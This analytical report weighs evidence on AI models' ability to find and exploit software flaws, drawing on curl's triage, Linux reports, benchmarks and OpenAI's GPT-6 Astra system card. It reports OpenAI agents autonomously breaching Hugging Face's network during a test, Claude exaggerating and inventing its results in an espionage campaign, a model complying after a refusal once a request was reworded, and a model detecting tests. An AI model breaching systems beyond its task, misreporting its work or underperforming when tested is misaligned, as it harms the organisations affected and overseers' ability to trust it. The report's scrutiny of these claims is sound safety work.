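The networking tool curl gives a much less flattering picture, with better figures for rejected reports. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but the access never came, and somebody else ran the scan and sent him the results. Six months later the project joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, and again Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported what the curl team made of each batch:

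| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs, or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 (low severity) | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 (all low severity) | 36 | 4 |

The May report labelled all five of its findings "confirmed", which amused Stenberg because only the model had confirmed them. It also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and he found hardly any false positives among them. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing", and he saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools.

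Before Mythos Preview scanned curl, other AI tools had already done so, leading to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more CVE records. Stenberg points out that the bugs left after each round are harder to find. The scan therefore tested what Mythos Preview could add in a small and already unusually well-examined codebase, and it added little. That counts against the idea that the model can find a class of flaws that other tools can't, but it doesn't show what the model would have found in the same code a year earlier.

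The November batch helps explain how Anthropic's reviewers can judge more than 90% of findings valid while maintainers reject most of them. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing, but only five (11%) described what curl considers a vulnerability. Stenberg described the reports as high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. One report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

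The 11% might have been higher earlier in the year, because curl had recently raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability and some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have met the old one. Anthropic had not oversold the batch, rating 44 of the 45 low severity and one medium. Vulnerability reports from other sources also often turn out to be ordinary bugs, though at a lower rate of about 43% in the rest of 2026, compared with 80% of this batch.

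Invented vulnerability reports were once a serious problem for the curl project, but they have practically disappeared since the spring. AI played some part in all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports that curl received in the months before November, and by then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In early May, the project's all-time total was 188. By late May, however, nobody had reported a flaw that curl rated high severity since the one it published in October 2023.

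### Linux and Cloudflare

Linux developers saw the same change before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel developer, as saying that the private list for security reports used to get two or three a week. That rose to about ten a week during 2025, but the additional reports were all worthless AI output. By early 2026 the list was getting five to ten reports a day, and most were correct. These reports came before the announcement, so models other than Mythos Preview almost certainly produced most of them.

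He also said that different people had begun reporting the same bug, and that this happened every day. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, has since complained of "enormous duplication". According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's documentation now warns that several researchers often report the same AI-found bug to the list on the same day. These duplicates are a nuisance for maintainers, but they give anyone assessing claims about AI an accidental replication. If several people with ordinary tools find a bug within hours of each other, finding it did not require one exceptional model.

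As at curl, a correct report does not always describe a security problem. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed new guidance because most of the security reports prompted by automated tools should have been filed as regular bugs. Kroah-Hartman, in *Documentation*, approved a related change stating that reports usually meet the kernel's standards when the sender has verified both the problem and the proposed fix. Even so, *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) describes a rise in CVE records fixed per release from around 500 to nearly 2,000. This is evidence that people are finding far more bugs, but it does not show that the danger has quadrupled.

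In May, Anthropic attributed 400 vulnerabilities to the infrastructure company Cloudflare, which published its own account the same month. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its code repositories and calls the model "a real step forward", but gives no count of findings, confirmations or rejections. The account is valuable because Cloudflare also ran other leading models through the same harness, a comparison few others could make. Those models found "a fair number" of the same bugs but fell short at joining several small flaws into a working exploit. They would describe an interesting bug well, then stop without establishing whether anyone could exploit it.

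Cloudflare also describes the process around the model. About 50 agents search at once, each for one type of flaw in one part of the code. A separate agent, with different instructions, tries to disprove each finding, and others merge duplicates and check whether an attacker's input could reach the bug from outside. Cloudflare considers this reachability check the most important step. It might also have filtered out many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs, since Stenberg complains of odd combinations of options that no real application would use.

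Even with all this in place, a result could depend on how a request was worded. Mythos Preview sometimes refused a request but agreed when staff rephrased it, even though Anthropic had supplied the model without the extra safeguards of its public models.

### Finding a flaw and recognising one

Within days of the April announcement, other researchers began testing whether ordinary models could find the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. They gave the models different amounts of help, which explains why their results appear to conflict. A model working unaided must choose where to look among thousands of files, notice the flaw, and rule out many suspicious but harmless passages. If the tester gives it the right file, most of the search is already done. If the tester gives it the faulty function and asks what is wrong, the model only has to recognise the flaw.

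In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave models the most help. Fort works at AISLE, whose AI scanner was among those that had already examined curl. He isolated the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, explained where its input came from, and asked eight models to assess it. All eight spotted the flaw, including a small model that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the chunks of text by which providers measure usage). On the subtler 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, only one of the eight reconstructed the whole problem, and another reported that the code was sound.

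After a reader's challenge, Fort also showed six of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, three times each. All six had flagged the faulty version every time, but they also flagged the corrected version in 12 of 18 attempts, and only one model correctly cleared it all three times. A scanner with this rate of false alarms would be useless by itself. If one function in 1,000 were faulty and a model flagged two-thirds of the sound ones, it would raise about 667 alarms to find one flaw. Most sound code looks less suspicious than a freshly repaired function, so the real rate should be lower, but even a 5% rate would mean about 50 false alarms for each flaw. Fort argues that this is why the surrounding system matters more than the model. His company sells such a system and so benefits from that conclusion, though he is open about what his tests leave out.

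*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested five models on the same two flaws, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD, and varied how much code the models were given. Each model made eight attempts at each flaw. Given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 attempts. Given just the faulty function, the three leading commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw every time. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult even then. Claude Opus 4.6 explained it fully in one of eight attempts, and Google's Gemini missed it in all eight.

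A test on a larger set of flaws had a similar result. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on six flaws that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos Preview or that public evidence linked to it. They gave each model the file containing the flaw, without any hint about the flaw, and allowed three attempts per flaw. An answer counted only if it gave the location, the cause, a way for an attacker to trigger the flaw and a plausible effect. A person judged every answer.

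| Model, as the paper names it | Successful attempts | Flaws found as the assigned target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 18 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |

The models mostly failed by settling early on another plausible problem in the same file. In the middle row, the model labeled "Claude Opus 4.7" appears to be the much older Claude Opus 4, because the identifier that David and Gervais list for it carries a date in May 2025. The test also limited the models to read-only tools and 15 minutes per stage, whereas Anthropic's process let the model run the program and test suspected bugs.

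Three attempts is also a small sample. A model that finds a given flaw half the time will miss it three times in a row in one case out of eight. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a success rate of one in 18, fifty attempts would produce at least one success about 94% of the time. Anthropic searched with many copies of its model and repeated attempts, so part of the model's apparent advantage may come from the larger number of attempts.

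None of these tests included Mythos Preview, which is their most important gap. Six successes in 54 attempts would be strong evidence that Mythos Preview is exceptional if it had succeeded 40 times under the same limits, but weak evidence if it had succeeded eight times.

#### New flaws from ordinary models

New discoveries avoid the problem of hindsight. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), Niels Provos describes testing models on the OpenBSD flaw, in which he had a personal interest because he had committed the code containing it in 1998. He pointed the publicly available Claude Sonnet 4.6 at that code, and it identified the flaw but did not demonstrate it. Claude Opus 4.6 then reproduced the crash on a running system with "some manual steering". Provos acknowledges that the models recognized the flaw with an expert's help.

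Provos then used his own open-source harness on other software and reports previously unknown flaws and significant bugs in four widely used projects. One was an 18-year-old flaw that GLM 5.1, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), found without his steering. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet or GLM and $150 with Opus. To judge how severe the GLM finding was, Provos needed a stronger model and guided it himself. That model refused to complete an exploit, so the attempt doesn't show whether it could have. A smaller model could not operate the harness at all. Provos withheld the names of the projects while their maintainers worked on fixes, so readers have little way to check his findings, as is largely the case with Anthropic's.

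*Code-Augur* (2026) reports that a scanning system of the same name, running on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, found in two and a quarter hours and for $1.39 a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos Preview had reported first. This was a single flaw, chosen because it was already known, so the price leaves out the cost of searching code where there was nothing to find.

This evidence contradicts the claim that only a restricted model can find serious unknown flaws. Provos's discoveries and the duplicates on the Linux list are much stronger evidence against it than Fort's eight out of eight, which shows only that many models can recognize such a flaw. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at turning flaws into working exploits when it appeared. Cloudflare saw the difference in its own harness. The models Fort tested, which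 had no tools, did not find the method Mythos Preview had used to complete the FreeBSD exploit, although some proposed untested alternatives. It is still unclear whether Mythos Preview also found more flaws per dollar than its rivals, because nobody has published a test that uses the same code, harness and budget and also counts false alarms.

### The PHP patches of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical vulnerabilities. The pair, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker without an account take over a server. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI called the pair "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

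The flaws need little further validation. PHP's maintainers treated them as an emergency, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told organisations to patch immediately, according to *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws even before the patches came out. The many websites that went offline that day are weaker evidence. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that operators took them down as a precaution, which does not show that anyone had hacked them.

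The AI's contribution is harder to establish. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026) reports that researchers said AI "was used to uncover" the weakness, EconoTimes writes of AI-assisted research, and Popular AI says that AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks. These descriptions would fit both a model that did nearly all the work and a skilled researcher who used a model for part of it. The claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did is also hard to check, because an attacker who already knew of them would have kept quiet. The early exploitation attempts don't show whether attackers knew first, because they may have come from people who had only just heard about the flaws.

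### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case of an AI system breaking into a real network is the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had got into part of its production infrastructure. It did not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and says the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. Hugging Face staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

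Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* attributes the intrusion to several models the company had been testing on a hacking benchmark with their refusals reduced.

Hugging Face had described an AI-driven attack from its own records before any developer had a stake in the account. OpenAI then confirmed that its models were responsible, despite some damage to its reputation, although its reference to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" also reads as promotion. The target was a working company's network, with real defences and staff, rather than a cyber range. One such intrusion is enough to show that the models could carry out a long attack outside the laboratory.

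It is less clear which model was responsible. OpenAI's July statement named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, says that a research model never meant for release was mainly responsible. Many agents had also shared their discoveries, so the result does not show what one agent could do alone. The case therefore does not prove that a customer with GPT-5.6 Sol could have done the same.

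OpenAI says that no human directed the dangerous actions. Only OpenAI's records can show what instructions the agents had received, since Hugging Face's records cover what happened on its own servers. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's account as an adviser to OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation on the same day, but it examined why the models had misbehaved, not how skilled they were at hacking.

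### The espionage campaign of 2025

In an earlier case, outsiders had to rely almost entirely on the developer's word. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding against a small number. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. It also said that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. This admission makes the report more believable.

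Security researchers complained that the report contained too little technical evidence. It named no victims and gave no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses or fingerprints of malicious files) that security teams normally share after an attack. Other organisations could have used these to search their own records for the same intruders, and some might have confirmed the report's account. Anthropic had an obvious reason to protect the victims' identities, but not every technical trace would reveal them.

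The figure of 80% to 90% is also likely to overstate Claude's share of the work, even if Anthropic counted honestly, because Anthropic can see what passes through its own service but not the planning or manual work that attackers do elsewhere. The campaign is reasonable evidence that attackers were already using Claude in real operations in 2025, but it doesn't reliably show how little they needed to do themselves.

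### Successes without a record of failures

Cases like these establish a minimum level of ability under real conditions, even if the model fails later tests. They rarely allow a success rate to be calculated, because hardly anyone publishes the number of attempts. One intrusion in ten attempts would be reported the same way as one in ten thousand. Published cases also overrepresent successes, because a scan that finds nothing rarely becomes a blog post and a failed attack often goes unnoticed.

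Field reports also lack a comparison group. AI may have made the difference in finding the PHP flaws, which had survived for years before AI-assisted researchers reported them, but more people are also searching old code now. Nobody knows what equally determined researchers would have found without AI. Records of human help are also scarce. Mozilla and Provos describe in general terms where people stepped in, but neither has published a full log.

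Still, a lack of serious findings or known attacks is not reassuring. The low severity of the findings in curl may reflect decades of careful maintenance as much as any limit of the models, and there may be no known attacks because attackers lack access to the models or because nobody has caught them.

curl has gone furthest towards supplying the missing failures. Since 26 October 2026 the project has asked researchers to submit any flaw below high severity as a public issue, where its maintainers post their verdicts and anyone can dispute them. Outsiders can now count for themselves how many reports the project accepts, though not how many scans found nothing to report.

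## Developers' own tests in system cards

Developers can give a model the same task many times, count the failures, and test an older model on it for comparison. They publish these results, which field reports lack, in system cards. The cyber section of a card usually contains benchmark scores, expert-supervised trials, and a summary of outside testers' findings, followed by the developer's rating of the model against its own thresholds.

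OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, is worth studying closely because Astra was the first model the company rated Critical and because the company distrusted its own best result.

### The tests behind the rating

By September, OpenAI's older tests had stopped being useful. The company retired its internal capture-the-flag set, CVE-Bench (which it had also used to identify models at the High level), and VulnLMP. It adopted four public benchmarks and added two of its own. The scores below come from the system card and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

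| Test | Material | What counts as success | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | Partial credit, up to running any code | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 20 newer V8 flaws | Running any code | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in C and C++ programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Running code on a remote target through the intended flaw | 42.4% | 30.3% |
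| SEC-bench Pro | 183 flaws in V8 and Firefox's JavaScript engine | Finding the flaw and triggering it | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs without source code | Meeting all six objectives for a program | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 software components, all but one with zero-days | Retrieving a protected string | 45.5% | 4.5% |

These tests measure different skills. The two versions of ExploitBench and ExploitGym point the model to a known flaw and require it to produce a working exploit. SEC-bench Pro tests finding flaws, and SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its compiled form. Only Sandbox Bench consistently requires the model to find and exploit zero-days, as described in the first condition for a Critical rating.

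Sandbox Bench is also small, with only 22 targets. Astra succeeded on 10 of them and Sol on one. A lead that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 95% Wilson interval for Astra's success rate is wide, from about 27% to 65%. The targets are less well defended than the definition requires. They resemble components that OpenAI uses as a first layer of protection, inside further layers such as virtual machines.

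OpenAI gives no scores that would indicate a dangerous level on its cyber tests, although it does for the biological tests in the same card. For example, a test of predicting which modified virus shells will assemble properly has an indicative threshold of 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528. For a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, the reference point is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Without either kind of reference point, the cyber scores show that Astra is well ahead of Sol but not how far either model is from Critical.

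### What a perfect score leaves out

*ExploitBench*, by Lee and Brumley of Carnegie Mellon, treats exploitation as a series of steps. They built the benchmark to record how far a model gets, because other benchmarks score only one step. An automatic grader checks for 16 capabilities. The lowest is reaching the faulty code. Higher ones include triggering the flaw and reading or writing the program's memory, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code inside the program.

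OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each of the 41 flaws. The model earns full credit for a flaw if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution. Otherwise, its score for that flaw is the number of different capabilities it showed across the five attempts, divided by 16. The benchmark score is the average over all 41 flaws.

Astra can therefore get a perfect score without succeeding every time. If each attempt at a flaw independently had a 65% chance of success, Astra's chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.35<sup>5</sup>, or 99.5%, and it would score 100% on the whole benchmark about 80% of the time. This scoring method mostly hides reliability, which matters to an attacker when a failed attempt might crash the target and alert its owner.

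ExploitBench also cannot measure any further increase in capability. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so the benchmark cannot distinguish between Astra's reasoning settings, or between Astra and a stronger successor. It can still measure efficiency, such as how many tokens a model needs to score 100%.

Saturation can hide differences well before scores reach 100%. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 specialised for security work. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, it scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, against 81.8% for the ordinary model. On ExploitGym the scores were 39.5% and 25.95%. A reader who saw only the CyberGym scores would think specialisation had changed little. The two benchmarks may also test different skills, but Epoch AI, a research organisation,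 reports the same problem in early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. Scores on many of the tests were so close to the maximum that Mythos Preview's large lead in writing exploits hardly showed.

SRE-Bench may also soon be too easy to be useful. It first appeared in OpenAI's system cards in September, and Astra already solved 99.2% of its 262 tasks when allowed four attempts, leaving about two unsolved.

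#### When the model has seen the answers

OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score was inflated because its training data had included the answers or something close to them, a problem known as contamination. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of V8 flaws once Google has fixed them, and training data taken from the web will include many of these accounts.

OpenAI gave Astra the description and patch for a flaw, CVE-2023-6702, but Astra failed to build a working exploit for it. Astra then sketched an exploit for a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, from memory and used it to run its own code. This worked because an old build of V8 contains not only the flaw under test but also others discovered later.

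Remembering a published flaw and using it against outdated software is a real ability, but ExploitBench was designed to measure a different one, which is much closer to discovering zero-days. ExploitGym requires the model to retrieve a secret string from the target, and a second AI system then judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. This check guards against the model substituting another flaw it remembers, but the model may still have read about the intended one.

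Even without contamination, ExploitBench would provide little evidence of a model's ability to find flaws, because the model receives a description of each flaw, the code that fixed it and a set of debugging tools. The target is V8 alone, not a complete browser, with its usual hardening where the build supports it.

### The twenty newer vulnerabilities

To avoid the contamination, OpenAI built its own version of the benchmark from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training cutoff. The flaws span 13 stable releases of Chrome. Astra's score fell to 39.0% on this version.

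These results do not show that memory accounted for the other 61 points. The original benchmark gives partial credit and counts the best of five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of arbitrary code execution. The newer test also includes official Chrome releases as targets, and OpenAI cautions that some of the 20 flaws may not permit code execution, which would make a score of 100% impossible. To isolate the effect of memory, OpenAI would have to score both sets the same way and match them for difficulty.

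The table also overstates Astra's improvement over the older model, Sol. It lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, a sevenfold difference. To its credit, OpenAI explains in a footnote that Sol kept running into the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, which real customers would not face, and that it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Compared with that score, Astra's is about 3.4 times as high. One setting can therefore halve a score, which would have mattered far more if OpenAI had been using the result to argue that a model was *below* a threshold.

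The published scores of 39.0%, 11.5% and 5.5% are consistent with 78, 23 and 11 successes in 200 attempts, perhaps ten at each of the 20 flaws. With only one attempt per flaw, every score would be a multiple of 5%. The precision of Astra's 39.0% depends on how much the flaws vary in difficulty. If all 20 were equally difficult, 200 independent attempts would give a 95% interval of about 32% to 46%. At the other extreme, if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and always failed on the rest, repeat attempts would add no information. There would effectively be only 20 observations, and the interval would widen to about 18% to 60%.

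Those two possibilities also pose different dangers. A model that exploits the same eight of 20 flaws every time gives an attacker a dependable tool for certain kinds of flaw, while a model that exploits any flaw two times in five can eventually exploit almost all of them, given enough attempts. Publishing the results for each flaw would show which is closer to the truth. It would add little security risk, because all 20 flaws are already public, and with the CVE numbers another laboratory could rebuild the test.

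Testing a model on material from after its training cutoff only rules out answers it memorized in training. If the model can search the web during the test, it can still look up an exploit published the week before, so readers need to know whether the newer test ran offline, as ExploitGym did.

While working on the newer flaws, Astra found two zero-days, which it cannot have memorised, and used them in its exploits. This was the most informative result for the rating, although the score does not reflect it.

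### Tests on a real browser and operating system

The card's strongest evidence comes from trials in which OpenAI's own security experts set Astra to work on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI gave the model a goal, the source code, a working copy of the target and common research tools such as debuggers. Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, at the highest effort setting the card mentions. It had web access and up to 64 subagents (helper copies working in parallel).

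OpenAI allowed the experts to supervise for safety and check the results, but prohibited them from offering ideas or influencing the direction of the research. In most AI-assisted security research, by contrast, a person points the model to a promising part of the code and steers it away from dead ends.

In the browser trial, Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. According to OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, the finished exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file.

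A person did intervene between the two stages. This would be a serious objection to calling the result autonomous if the experts had told Astra which protections were missing and how to defeat them. If they only asked it to repeat the job on the public release, they were correcting their own set-up, and the result still counts as autonomous. The exact message would show which of these happened.

In the operating-system trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to produce an exploit that gives an ordinary user full administrator control. Such an exploit is useful only to an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. OpenAI's two accounts of this trial differ. On 1 September, the company wrote that Astra had combined multiple flaws into the exploit. Two days later, it wrote in the card that Astra had found multiple flaws and used one of them. The difference matters because chaining flaws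 is harder than using one, and is one of the skills on which developers compare their models.

The card also leaves out the number of attempts. OpenAI refers to "several" long evaluations on targets "including" a browser and an operating-system kernel, and describes two successes. Astra's record is perfect if those were the only two targets, but much less impressive, though still alarming, if there were ten.

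OpenAI has reported the flaws to the maintainers but withholds the product names because the flaws may remain unpatched. That is a sound reason for secrecy, but only until the patches are out. OpenAI could then name the CVE records, and the maintainers could confirm that the flaws were new and how severe they were.

### Does the evidence meet the definition?

OpenAI's rating appears to be based on the first of its two conditions for Critical, which requires working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The company's own tests all involved finding flaws, analysing programs and building exploits. The second condition requires novel attacks from start to finish, and the only tests in the card that resemble this are scenarios run by Irregular.

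There is good evidence for "zero-day" and "exploit" if OpenAI's account of the trials is accurate, but little for "many". The public record covers one browser and one operating system, plus two zero-days in V8 and some successes against less hardened components. OpenAI's launch post nevertheless uses the plural, describing exploits in "hardened browsers" and "hardened operating-systems". Irregular saw Astra succeed against real software but not against any fully hardened target, which OpenAI acknowledges in the card but omits from the launch post.

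In the card's overview, OpenAI also paraphrases the definition more loosely, and Astra fits the paraphrase better than the original. OpenAI replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step" and omits the phrase about exploits "of all severity levels".

Even so, the rating seems reasonable. A model that can break a current browser and a hardened kernel within two days, with no expert guidance, can very probably do the same to other software of similar quality. Waiting for proof on "many" systems would mean developing the model for longer without the stronger safeguards. But the rating is OpenAI's cautious inference from a few successes and should not be quoted as a measurement.

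Earlier ratings were worded more cautiously. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI said it was "treating" Sol and two smaller models in the same family as High. A company can do this merely because it can't rule out that a model is High. For Astra, OpenAI wrote that it believed the model *met* the Critical threshold, which is a stronger claim and needs more evidence.

### What readers can find in the cards

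A test result is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the developer obtained it. The table lists nine details that matter most in cyber tests and shows how fully the Astra card and launch post supply them.

| Detail | What OpenAI discloses | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which release of GPT-5.6 Sol served for comparison | Which development version of Astra took each cyber test |
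| Safeguards | Off for ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the expert-led trials | Whether the ExploitBench result published on 1 September came from the same configuration |
| Tools | Codex, web access and 64 subagents in the expert-led trials; no internet in ExploitGym | Web access during the test on newer V8 flaws |
| Budget | Hours taken in the expert-led trials; a token cap but no time limit in ExploitGym | Tokens or money spent in the expert-led trials |
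| Number of runs | Five per flaw on ExploitBench; one and four on SRE-Bench | Attempts and targets in the expert-led trials |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for some tests of resistance to misuse | Intervals for the cyber scores in the launch table |
| Grading | Described for every public benchmark | How often the AI judges make mistakes |
| Failures | Results by category on Sandbox Bench; one failed exploit described in detail | Any failures in the expert-led trials |
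| Outside findings | OpenAI's summary of Irregular's results | Conditions that only Irregular's own report describes |

OpenAI's two accounts of its ExploitBench run leave it unclear which safeguards were active, if any. In the launch post, OpenAI says it ran the benchmark without production safeguards. In the announcement two days earlier, it attributed the same perfect score to the model as available through Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme where safeguards are looser but not necessarily absent.

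Grading can also change between cards. On SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI decided that the public grader was not accurate enough at tracing a triggered flaw to its cause, so it added an AI system to audit each solution and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer. It also updated the scoring of ExploitBench to match the public leaderboard, which raised scores slightly. Both changes may be improvements, but they make it unsafe to compare scores from one card to the next. On ExploitGym, for example, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, and OpenAI reported 30.3% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in September. These scores don't establish which model was better, because the models differed in specialisation and the September runs used an updated version of the benchmark with no time limit.

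The launch table also gives each model's highest score at any effort setting. This is the right choice for a test of dangerous ability, since an attacker would use the best setting too, but the score doesn't show the performance a typical user would see.

Summaries can make an outside finding sound more serious than it was. In the card, OpenAI lists mobile phones among the products in which Irregular's tests found zero-days. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, one such flaw let an app that already had permission to read text messages also change or delete them. That is a real security flaw, but much less serious than a takeover of the phone.

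#### Which model took the test

Model names no longer reliably identify which version a developer tested. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic released to its partners in April. Some outside benchmark results came from the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. People who concluded from those results that Mythos Preview was nothing special had read them correctly, but the results did not apply to the version that partners received.

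OpenAI's model names can also leave it unclear which version was tested. OpenAI released a second version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August but kept the July version in Codex, and it distinguishes the two by month. The Astra comparison uses the version in Codex, so it must be the July one. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised security model that OpenAI launched in November with its own system card. Anthropic uses different names for models with different safeguards. OpenAI's launch table lists ExploitGym scores for Claude Fable, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that they belong to Mythos, which it describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. Fable might refuse the same tasks for an ordinary customer.

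#### GPT-6.2 and Mythos Preview

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the cyber evaluations that informed the Critical assessment from "additional informational assessments". This is clearer than the earlier card, whose readers had to guess which tests had carried weight. OpenAI rated both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Within eleven weeks of one model first reaching that level, both OpenAI's flagship and its everyday model had reached it. Readers can therefore no longer tell from the label alone which of the company's models is more dangerous.

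Mowshowitz also highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it is being tested. This mainly casts doubt on low cyber capability scores, because a model that detects a test could perform below its ability but can't fake a working exploit.

Anthropic's 245-page card for Mythos Preview has a seven-page cyber section. *Section 3*, a summary of those pages, describes a model that saturates nearly all existing cyber benchmarks. It solved every task in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles, on every scored attempt, which shows only that its ability exceeds what Cybench can measure. The more important claim was that the model could find zero-days in open and closed software and write exploits for them with little human steering. Anthropic relied on demonstrations to support this claim, as OpenAI later did with Astra. Anthropic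 also published long technical accounts of individual exploits alongside the card. For flaws that already have patches, these accounts give outside experts far more to check than OpenAI's two anonymous targets do.

### Reporting standards

The most developed standard for this kind of reporting, *STREAM*, was written for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues published it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It aims to give developers a template for presenting results and to let outsiders judge whether a report contains enough detail to assess the tests' rigor. It covers how a test relates to a real threat, how the developers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's best performance, what the model scored, how people perform on the same tasks, and how the results led to a conclusion.

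Most of this applies unchanged to cybersecurity. By that measure, the Astra card does well on how its benchmarks were built and graded. It does poorly on human performance, which is missing from the cyber section, and on showing how the results support the conclusion. OpenAI never says which results would have led it to rate Astra below Critical.

A version for cyber tests would need some additional requirements, all of which developers could meet without helping attackers. A biology question usually has one answer, but an exploit may take hundreds of attempts and cost thousands of dollars, so developers should report the success rate per attempt and the total spent. They should also state whether the model had internet access and whether exploiting a flaw other than the intended one counted as success. For zero-days, they should also commit to naming the flaws once patches exist.

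Evidence on how complete system cards are is patchy. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores AI companies on what they disclose, found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. However, the index had changed some of its criteria, and it covers much besides safety tests, such as training data. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, writes that Anthropic's system cards contain a lot that OpenAI's lack. He has read more of these documents than most people, but he is giving an impression rather than a count.

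### How far to trust a card

The argument against relying on system cards is that the developer chooses the tests, runs them, decides which results to describe at length and interprets them. It can also retire a benchmark or adjust a grader, and it publishes the card when it most wants customers. An outsider who suspects a mistake usually can't repeat the test, because the public model refuses to write exploits.

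A system card is still useful when outsiders can't run the tests, because it is often the only public record that anyone did. Nearly every weakness described above is visible because OpenAI disclosed it: the recalled flaw, the browser copy with missing protections, the turn limit that held Sol back, and Irregular's failures on hardened targets. The card also has a dated list of changes. The 22 September entry, for instance, records that a wrong setting had affected Astra's scores on a medical benchmark.

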